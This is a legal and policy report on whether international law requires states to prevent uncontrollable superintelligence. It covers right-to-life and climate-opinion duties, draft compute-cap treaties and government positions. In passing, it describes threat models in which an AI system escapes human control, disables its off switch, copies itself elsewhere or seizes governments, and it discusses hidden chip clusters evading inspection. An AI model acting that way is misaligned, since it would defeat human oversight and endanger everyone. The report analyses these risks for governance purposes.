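The third premise has gained support since they wrote. The Rio Declaration's wording only removes an excuse for delay. James Crawford, one of the dissenters in the Marshall Islands case, wrote in the 2019 edition of his textbook that the precautionary principle can be read to mean that precautionary regulation is justified, which does not make it compulsory. But judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised in 2011 that a state sponsoring seabed mining breaches its duty of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The International Court of Justice adopted this reasoning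 in July 2025, though only for environmental harm.

Druzin and colleagues also consider a stronger rule that would require developers to prove a system is safe before releasing it. They find the rule logical because developers know the most about their own products, but concede that it lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice held in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof.

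The fourth premise has better support, because human rights courts have often blamed governments for failing to control dangers created by others. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. The European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to prevent the disaster. The court has held in such cases that states must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. It has also applied the duty to protect life to natural disasters, so the threat need not come from a person. Druzin and colleagues infer that the duty would cover an AI system that had escaped human control.

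But an expert report had warned the Turkish authorities about the methane two years before the explosion, so that danger was well understood. For threats to particular people, the European court asks whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk". In 1997 it rejected a claim by neighbours of a Swiss nuclear power station who wanted a court hearing on its licence, because they had not shown that they faced a specific, grave and imminent danger. A claim based on the risk of extinction from AI would fail that test at present, because nobody can show that the danger is imminent.

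Druzin and colleagues reply that the test is too narrow for threats to society as a whole. They cite a complaint from Torres Strait Islanders in Australia, in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered a danger from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. In 2022 the committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their homes and culture, but not their right to life. Human rights bodies are evidently willing to examine distant threats, but the case is weak evidence that they will find a breach of the right to life before anybody has died.

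The argument therefore best supports the modest conclusion that a government with credible warnings of an AI catastrophe probably has to investigate them and respond reasonably. It is much harder to derive a duty to take any particular measure, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to others.

### The right to life and weapons

The fourth premise depends heavily on the Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, its non-binding interpretation of the right to life in the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights. The committee interprets the right broadly, so that states must protect people against "reasonably foreseeable threats" from private companies and may violate the right even if nobody dies (paragraph 7). This duty of due diligence requires a state to take reasonable measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens on it (paragraph 21). The committee mentions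 the precautionary approach only once, in paragraph 62, where it asks states to "pay due regard" to it in environmental matters. That helps Druzin and colleagues' argument, but the committee does not endorse the approach in general.

Paragraph 66, on weapons of mass destruction, replaced a less emphatic 1984 comment on nuclear weapons, according to LCNP, the disarmament lawyers' group Burroughs works for. The committee condemns the threat or use of such weapons, and now also tells states to stop developing, producing, testing and stockpiling them and to destroy their existing stocks.

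These instructions end with the words "all in accordance with their international obligations". A nuclear-armed state can therefore argue that it need only do what its treaties already require, and none of them sets a date for giving up its arsenal. Even so, unlike the Court in 1996, the committee did not leave open the case of a state in extreme danger.

Paragraph 65 has attracted less attention but is more useful for AI. It concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision. In the committee's view, states should not develop and operate such weapons "unless it has been established that their use conforms" with the right to life and other international law. This puts the burden of proof on the developer and applies in peacetime as well as war. A lawyer could argue by analogy that states should not allow superintelligence until somebody has established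 that people can control it. The analogy is imperfect because governments acquire weapons to use force, whereas companies mostly build general AI systems for civilian work.

The covenant also has gaps in its coverage. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that its main provisions are not directly enforceable in American courts. Neither country is subject to a regional human rights court. Druzin and colleagues can answer that the right to life is also customary law and so binds every state, but customary law provides no court in which to sue. A claimant would have better prospects against Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, because Britain accepts the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights.

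### What the climate opinion requires

In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change. UNRIC's *Climate* reports that the judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) contains the text, which is the best recent guide to how the Court might treat a global danger that private companies create.

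Customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the environment beyond their borders. Some governments argued that this duty covered only direct damage, such as smelter fumes drifting into the next country. The International Court of Justice disagreed in paragraph 134 of its 2025 climate opinion, relying on a remark in its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. That remark did little to help opponents of nuclear weapons at the time, but it is now part of the basis for a duty to protect the climate.

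The duty is one of conduct, so a state does not automatically break it when harm occurs. It must use all means reasonably available to prevent the harm (paragraph 135). The judges then explained what due diligence involves:

- A state must have laws, enforcement and monitoring that cover public and private operators (paragraphs 281 and 282).
- It must actively look for the scientific information it needs to judge the risk, as far as its resources allow (paragraph 283).
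- It must do more if it is richer or more capable (paragraphs 290 to 292).
- It must assess the risks of significant projects and, in some cases, notify and consult other states (paragraphs 295 to 299).

If the same standard applied to AI, a government could not plead ignorance of what its companies were training. It would need inspectors who understood the systems, legal authority to stop a dangerous project, and a way to warn other countries. The United States and China would have to do more than states with no advanced AI industry, because they have more expertise and more control over the companies.

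The Court also treated risk differently than it had in 1996, when it declined to quantify the chance of nuclear escalation. In paragraph 275 of the climate opinion, the judges wrote that whether an activity poses a risk of significant harm depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm. The more probable and serious the harm, the more a state must do. Severity matters for AI because the possible harm is so large. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than most estimates of the toll of the Second World War. No court has endorsed this arithmetic, but a judge who had to consider severity would find it hard to ignore a risk of extinction just because it was unlikely.

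The opinion would be hard to apply to some AI catastrophes because the duty concerns the environment, and an AI system that seized control of governments might not damage it. An engineered pandemic might be covered, since the Court has described the environment as including "the very health of human beings". An older rule is not limited to pollution. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters killed dozens of British sailors, and in 1949 the Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. But "knowingly" would be hard to prove against a government that sincerely believed its companies' systems were safe.

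The evidence for catastrophic risk from AI is also weaker than the evidence for climate change. The judges called the standard for protecting the climate "stringent", largely because they considered the risk "indisputably established". They relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports governments have accepted for decades as the best available science. AI has no scientific body of comparable standing, and prominent researchers disagree about whether losing control of AI is likely or even possible.

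A duty to prevent extinction is of little use if nobody can enforce it until extinction has happened. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually takes place. Procedural duties are more useful because a state can breach them before any harm occurs. In 2015 the Court found that Costa Rica violated international law by building a road along a river without first assessing the road's environmental effects, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. A state that let a company train a very dangerous AI system without any assessment might likewise be in breach before anything went wrong.

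Most governments have welcomed the climate opinion. The General Assembly's vote to support it in May 2026 was far more one-sided than the votes on the nuclear opinion, which is some evidence that states accept the duty of prevention as law. The United States voted against the resolution and had left the Paris climate agreement that January. It is still bound by customary law, and the Court said that states outside the climate treaties must show that their policies meet their customary duties. But no procedure compels the United States to show this, and voting for the resolution doesn't commit other governments to cutting emissions any faster.

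### If the General Assembly asked about superintelligence

Suppose the Assembly asked the Court whether international law permits developing superintelligence without assured means of controlling it. No UN body has asked this. The reasoning below is this report's own, but it follows the main steps of the 1996 opinion.

| Step | Nuclear weapons in 1996 | Probable answer on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
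| Specific treaty | Partial bans only | No ban |
| Custom | Division over deterrence prevented a rule | No ban, and very little practice |
| General principles | Use generally violates the law of war | States must control the risk, which may mean stopping some projects |
| State survival | Court could not decide | Poor excuse in peacetime |
| Negotiation | Duty to conclude disarmament talks | Duty to cooperate in good faith |

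No existing treaty names superintelligence. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is the first binding treaty on AI risks, but Druzin and colleagues note that it does not address extinction. It requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban, but leaves the decision to that party. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop pathogens as weapons, including those designed with AI, but it does not restrict the AI itself. In 1996 the International Court of Justice remarked that states normally outlaw weapons of mass destruction by name, so it would probably infer that existing treaties do not outlaw superintelligence.

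Customary international law would not restrict catastrophic AI either. Several companies say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence, and their governments do not treat this as an admission of wrongdoing. The Bletchley Declaration acknowledged a potential for catastrophe but did not describe anything as illegal. Opponents of nuclear weapons could at least cite decades of General Assembly resolutions and half a century without nuclear war, and opponents of superintelligence have no comparable record. No alliance has yet based its defence on superintelligence, which gives them a modest advantage. Alliances' reliance on nuclear weapons kept a customary ban from forming, and that practice has no settled equivalent in AI, though one could develop quickly.

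General principles would give opponents of superintelligence a better case than opponents of nuclear weapons had. In 1996 the Court made the right to life and environmental duties depend largely on the rules governing war and self-defence. But the law of war does not govern a company that trains a model in peacetime, and the company is not defending anyone against an armed attack. Human rights and the duty to prevent harm would therefore apply directly, because the judges would have no reason to treat them as secondary.

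The role of private companies weakens the case somewhat. If a government built an uncontrollable system that killed people, it might have taken life arbitrarily, but if a company built the system, the government would be responsible only for its own lack of care. The Court would therefore have to devote much of its opinion to what care a government must take, which is a harder question than whether a government may fire a missile.

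Governments would probably invoke state survival again. They could argue that a country whose rival builds superintelligence first may lose its independence, and so must be free to build its own. But the 1996 survival clause concerned a state acting in extreme self-defence, and a rival's research programme is not an attack. The general law on necessity does not help them either, because a state may plead necessity only against a grave and imminent peril, and only if its response does not seriously harm an essential interest of other states or of the international community. An experiment that might kill everyone endangers such an interest. Bedjaoui's objection that a state should not put its own survival above mankind's is also stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons, since an uncontrolled system could destroy the country that built it.

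Still, judges might be reluctant to tell one country to stop while its rival continued. They could consider the rival's conduct when deciding what is reasonable, which would weaken the duty when it matters most.

The Court would have a weaker basis for finding a duty to negotiate than it had in 1996, when it could rely on the disarmament promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No AI treaty contains a similar promise. The climate opinion recognises a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment, which requires states to make good-faith efforts towards collective action but not to conclude treaties (paragraph 304). If the judges extended that duty to AI, the United States and China would have to talk seriously about the danger but would not have to reach an agreement.

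### Regulating a danger and forbidding it

A duty to regulate is different from a prohibition. If a country licenses its AI laboratories, inspects them and makes them test their systems, and one of them still loses control of a superintelligent model, the country may have met its duty, because due diligence is judged by effort. Under a ban on superintelligence, the country would have broken the law by allowing the laboratory to build the model, however careful everyone was.

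A California bill would have required developers, before training a powerful model, to be able to shut it down completely, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The European Union's AI Act provides for people to be able to halt certain high-risk systems while they are in use. Druzin and colleagues doubt that such measures would be enough, because a superintelligent system might disable its off switch or copy itself elsewhere.

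Doubt about whether superintelligence can be controlled could make a duty to regulate almost as strict as a ban. A state must use the means reasonably available to it, and refusing permission for a project is usually one of them. If the best evidence indicated that nobody knew how to control superintelligence, and that losing control could kill everyone, no inspection regime would be adequate. The government would have to stop the project, because no known way of developing superintelligence would be careful enough to satisfy the duty.

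This conditional prohibition would be weaker than a treaty ban in two respects. It would rightly end once a credible method of control appeared, but companies and governments would have strong incentives to announce one too early. It would also depend on how likely a catastrophe had to be before the prohibition applied, and neither the Court nor the Human Rights Committee has set a threshold. The climate opinion improves on the 1996 one because the judges wrote in paragraph 300 that whether a risk exists "should be determined objectively", so a government's stated belief that its laboratories were safe would not be enough. But without agreed evidence, two honest governments could reach opposite conclusions, and an international court might not want to choose between them.

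### Speculation, people abroad and political backlash

John McGinnis, an American law professor whom Druzin and colleagues quote, thinks the case against regulating AI now to address existential risk is overwhelming. He argues that the benefits of AI are certain and large, while there is no consensus that the danger exists, and that regulators will know more if they wait. Those benefits can include saved lives, so the right to life gives governments a reason to encourage some AI. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has recommended using AI against disease outbreaks.

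Druzin and colleagues reply that waiting for proof could mean waiting until nobody can correct the mistake. They also cite Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts a version of it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein recommends keeping a large margin of safety in such cases and choosing the cheapest measures that provide it.

This is persuasive, but a risk above zero cannot be enough on its own to trigger a legal duty. In August 2008 critics asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The court refused to intervene. Physicists had studied the risk and explained that cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

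The case for worrying about AI is stronger than that, since nothing similar has happened in nature and some of the people building the systems are warning about them. "Plausible indications" of risk is therefore a more defensible test than a probability above zero. That test would probably already justify compulsory assessment and monitoring. A complete halt would need stronger evidence because it is more burdensome.

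The second objection is that states owe human rights duties mostly to people at home. The Human Rights Committee would have states regulate companies whose activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad (paragraph 22), but the United States has long maintained that the covenant protects only people who are both within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint by six young people in Portugal against 32 other countries over their emissions, finding that the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction. Paragraph 402 of the United Nations text of the climate opinion leaves open when a state exercises jurisdiction outside its territory.

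The objection is serious for a local disaster, such as an AI-assisted attack on one foreign city. It has much less force for extinction, because a system that killed everyone would also kill the people of the country that built it. If that country were the United States, Americans could argue that their own government had failed to protect them, without having to settle what it owed to people abroad. The duty to prevent cross-border harm also avoids the problem, because states owe it to each other, so nobody has to show that the victims were under the control of the state that caused the harm.

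Asking the Court for an opinion on AI could also backfire. The 1996 opinion gave nuclear powers an official finding that no universal ban existed, and they have quoted it ever since. A similar finding on superintelligence would be accurate today, and companies would quote it too. Governments could also use the proceedings to file objections, which they could later cite to claim exemption from any new customary ban.

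Objections would be less useful against the duty to prevent harm, because that duty is already established. The United States and China could dispute how it applies to AI, but it would be too late for them to opt out. An opinion could also influence people who never intended to defy it, such as judges in national courts and officials writing licensing rules.

Much would depend on how the request is worded. In 1994 the Assembly asked a yes-or-no question about nuclear weapons, and its members were divided over the request. In 2023 it asked what states were obliged to do about the climate, and adopted the request by consensus. A question about states' obligations to prevent a loss of control over AI would let the Court describe duties that already exist. A reluctant government would also find that question easier to tolerate than one about whether its leading companies are breaking the law.

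## Draft treaties to stop superintelligence, and where governments stand

Existing law does not settle how dangerous an AI project must be before a government has to stop it. A treaty could set a numerical threshold. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such treaties, borrowing heavily from arms control.

An early attempt, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The idea became better known in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose writers admit that they are "not well-versed in international law".

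In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the same institute published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They concede that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

### A ceiling on computation

Article I of the November draft forbids each member to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone in its territory do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft presumes that any developer who exceeds the treaty's numerical limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This avoids the need to prove intent, which defeated the genocide argument against nuclear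 weapons in 1996.

The limits apply to training, the process that creates a model, and count the arithmetic operations it takes:

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ (a million billion billion) | Banned |
| More than 10²³, to train an existing model further | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
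| Less than 10²² | No approval needed |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not substantially retrain them. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁵ operations, and developers that cross it must do extra testing and reporting but may continue.

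Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Their draft instead limits computation, which inspectors can measure. According to a study the draft relies on, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as developers find ways to get more from each operation. At that rate, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit in December 2026 would achieve what took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in August 2025, more than DeepSeek-V3 used. A fixed ceiling would therefore become more permissive every year. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower it immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it.

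### Finding and watching the chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to make. Under Article V, members would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and bring it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

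Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly. They could also restrict the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

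Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is more practical because chip production is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. China's claim to Taiwan complicates inspections there, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

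Chips that companies already own would be harder to control. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. By their figures, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days, but that would produce something like a model from 2024 or 2025. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster more than three years. Inspections would therefore work best against very large projects, which matter most as long as dangerous AI still needs enormous amounts of computation.

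### Forbidding research

Article VIII of the November draft is meant to keep that true. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

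Each country would set up an agency to explain these rules to researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, track where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Whistleblowers would receive protection and, if necessary, asylum.

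Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary. They point to the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional when it silences private citizens. An idea would also be easier to hide than a data centre. Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

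In their draft, Scher and colleagues also assume that models already in use are safe to keep running. They judged in August 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. AI has since taken on a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, so a treaty adopted now might also have to control how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues expected such use to be harder to monitor than training.

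### Two governments in charge

The book's earlier draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency similar to the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Every member would have a vote in the agency's conference. A council made up of the UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states would run the agency and decide most questions by majority.

The November draft replaces this council with one that initially has two members, the United States and China. Both must agree on every decision, and either can veto the technical body's proposals. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small council can act quickly. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without restraining anyone else, the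 next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

This design fits the nuclear record, in which limits lasted when the strongest nuclear powers wanted them. However, under Article XIV the two council members, the United States and China, could amend the treaty for all the other parties, so Britain or India would be accepting limits that the two could later change without their consent. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty also accepted unequal obligations, but they knew what those obligations were when they joined.

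The two-member council also weakens inspections. Any member could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, and the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve the visit unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, and the *If Anyone Builds It* draft required a simple majority to approve one. The November draft relies instead on the two governments' spies and satellites, and gives both countries all the information the technical body collects.

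### States that stay out

Countries outside the treaty would have trouble getting AI chips, because members could not normally sell them chips or the machines that make them. Members could buy chips and run existing models under supervision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers civilian nuclear technology as a reward for joining.

If trade restrictions failed, Article XII would allow "Protective Actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence, whether or not their country had joined. These could include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

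This clause has the weakest legal basis of any in the draft. Scher and colleagues invoke Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but a training run in another country's data centre is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members also cannot agree among themselves to remove a non-member's protection under the Charter. The prohibition of aggression is a peremptory norm, so a treaty authorising aggression would be void.

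Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. These show that states sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but not that the law allows it. The United States and China would have a better legal route through the Security Council, which could authorise force unless Russia, Britain or France vetoed it. The draft lists an appeal to the Council among the steps to try first, but lets members skip it in an emergency.

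### Borrowed clauses

Scher and colleagues identify a precedent for nearly every article. Several of their main borrowings change the original considerably:

| Provision | Main model | What the draft changes |
|---|---|---|
| Not helping others acquire superintelligence | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Members must also support, or at least not obstruct, efforts to stop outsiders |
| Numerical limit on training | 1974 cap of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests | The limit is below what companies already do, as in the 1922 naval treaty that made navies scrap ships |
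| Declaring where chips are | START I, 1991 | Covers private property as well as weapons |
| Continuous monitoring | 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Inspectors enter the site instead of watching its gates |
| No interference with spy satellites | 1972 treaty on missile defences | Also protects other remote surveillance, including by computer |
| Challenge inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Both council members must approve |
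| Withdrawal after "extraordinary events" | Chemical Weapons Convention | Twelve months' notice instead of ninety days, and the state must give up its large chip clusters |

Scher and colleagues add that precedents show only that governments can agree to such clauses, not that the clauses would work for AI. The treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles both collapsed after the United States withdrew.

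No earlier arms treaty has a withdrawal clause like the draft's. A departing country would have to export or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and could still be attacked if it pursued superintelligence. A government that thought its rival was cheating would be more likely to break the treaty openly than to comply with these terms before leaving.

### When the limits would end

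The November draft has no expiry date, and its authors think a halt might last for decades. They suggest lifting the halt once researchers have a record of making AI reliably follow human intentions, experts agree that these methods would work on superintelligence, and governments can control misuse. An internationally monitored project might then develop superintelligence cautiously.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such an agreement should end. Finke reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found that none sets conditions for ending once it has succeeded. Their provisions for ending mostly cover members that want to leave early.

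Finke thinks a good condition for relaxing the limits would measure the danger accurately, be easy to check, leave governments enough freedom and have some precedent. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't measure the danger, and companies that expected the treaty to lapse would spend its last year preparing to race. A panel of experts might judge the danger better, but governments might not want to obey it. Counting accidents would be simple, but a period with few accidents from weak AI would reveal little about stronger systems, and someone could cause accidents deliberately to keep the limits in place.

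Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out how much safety progress should be enough to relax the limits. If members could not agree on its proposals by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A member could leave on four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre. He included this exit because a non-member might catch up, and would leave it out if none could.

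His version would be easier for governments to accept than a treaty without an end date. But supporters of the limits would have to win agreement to extend them, and a country that wanted to resume could refuse every proposal and then refuse the extension. New START, which had a fixed end date, expired in February 2026 with no replacement after its members stopped cooperating. An agreement that stayed in force until members approved the conditions would avoid this problem, though fewer states might join.

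### Punishing companies

A treaty on superintelligence would bind governments, but private companies do most of the development. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, suggests learning from the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. He worries mainly that a company could develop AI illegally in a lax country and then profit from it in a strict one. National regulators can't easily investigate what a company does around the world, so he wants some international oversight.

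Two features of the criminal court seem useful to him. Under the principle of complementarity, it takes a case only if national authorities are unable or unwilling to deal with it properly. An AI tribunal with the same rule could leave most enforcement to national courts. The court's member states must also help with its investigations, and a similar duty would matter when a company's managers, engineers and data centres are in different countries.

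Pearce raises most of the objections himself. The International Criminal Court tries people and has no power over companies, and building a forbidden model may not seem comparable to genocide. He thinks governments are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court. The United States and China, where such a court would be most needed, have never joined the existing one, which limits its authority there.

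Scher and colleagues mention in a footnote that governments might one day treat deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The main part of their draft relies on national penalties, which seems more realistic. American law already punishes companies for breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention. The European Union can fine companies up to €35 million, or more if they are very large, for banned AI practices. A treaty could require every member to adopt similar penalties and keep products of illegal training off its market. This would address much of Pearce's worry without a new court.

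### A public statement and a coalition without the great powers

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the first signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, and the total later passed 71,000.

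The statement is a petition with no legal effect. It does not specify who would measure the consensus or how much public support would be enough. This vagueness probably helped it attract people who agree on little else, but a treaty would have to specify both. The signatures would count towards customary law only if they changed a government's position.

Some campaigners think middle powers, countries with influence but without the largest AI industries, should be the first to ban superintelligence. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary published by the think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne argues that Britain should ban it at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. He believes no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control.

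The plan resembles the campaign for the nuclear prohibition treaty, which also began with willing governments. Nearly all members of that treaty promised only to remain without nuclear weapons. A British ban would require an immediate sacrifice, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But DeepMind's American owner could move the forbidden work abroad, so the ban might do more to show that Britain was serious than to delay superintelligence.

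Middle powers also control parts of the chip supply. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) points out that the most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants the United States to ban superintelligence first and then seek an international agreement. But a coalition without the United States could also use the supply chain. The Dutch government could refuse to license exports of the machines, which would be far more direct pressure than any signatory of the nuclear ban can apply to nuclear weapons.

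A country that used this power could face retaliation from Washington or Beijing, and Taiwan could hardly risk antagonising the United States, which it depends on for its defence. China is also developing its own chip industry. Miotti reports that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban. Neither government has adopted one.

### The case against a ban

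The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown in AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. Nvidia has a financial interest in continuing because it sells the chips, but that doesn't make the arguments against a ban wrong.

A long halt could have serious downsides. The same general abilities that worry Scher and colleagues might help researchers cure diseases or make poor countries richer, and the draft would postpone those benefits, possibly for decades. Its exemptions for medicine and self-driving cars would preserve only some of them, because much of AI's recent progress has come from general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues accept this downside and name others, including losses for investors and the end of America's technological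 lead.

Critics also fear how governments would use their new powers. The draft would let officials monitor scientists' jobs, suppress publications and decide who may use powerful computers, and it would give the final say to two governments, one of which runs a one-party state. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be a far worse concentration of power. That is a good answer if someone is likely to build superintelligence and keep it under control, but people who doubt this would be accepting surveillance to prevent a dictatorship they don't expect.

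The argument therefore depends on how large the risk is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and answers about an unprecedented event are partly guesswork. Scher and colleagues respond that no government would license a nuclear plant with anything close to a 10 percent chance of disaster.

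Scher and colleagues are right that a small chance of extinction can justify large sacrifices, but that doesn't make their draft treaty the best way to reduce it. Compulsory testing and a shared system for tracking chips would be much less burdensome than a ban on research, and would make a ban quicker to impose if the evidence of danger grew. If governments wait, though, they might recognise a dangerous system only after someone has trained it. Scher and colleagues themselves propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, partly because arms control has usually developed that way.

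### What governments have accepted

In December 2026 no treaty obliged any government to prevent superintelligence. Governments had mostly accepted declarations, and the few binding rules dealt with other matters:

| Text | Who accepted it | Legal force | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | European Union | Binding | Bans some uses of AI; testing and reporting for the largest models |
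| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Binding on them | Protects human rights; parties assess the need for bans |
| Leaders' statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | United States and China | Declaration | Humans must control the decision to use them |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Leaders from more than 20 countries | Declaration | Stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI |
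| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Declaration | Common evaluation and incident reporting |
| Bridgetown Call, November 2026 | Participants in a summit in Barbados | Declaration | More investment in AI for developing countries |

The United States opposes strong international rules. On 19 November President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In September he had gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times describes as mainly about self-regulation.

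Yet the American government has intervened when it saw a threat to national security. Miotti recounts that after Anthropic released Fable 5, a powerful model, in June 2026, the government used export controls to bar foreigners from it, which forced the company to take the model offline. The government can stop a company when it wants to, but it has not accepted that any other country may require it to do so.

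China's official position is more favourable to international institutions. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government called for AI to remain under human control and supported UN discussions about an international body to govern it. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, a clear reference to American restrictions on selling China advanced chips. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. None of this commits China to limit its own companies' training runs. China took a similar position in response to the 1996 nuclear opinion, when it supported disarmament treaties that the other nuclear powers were unlikely to accept.

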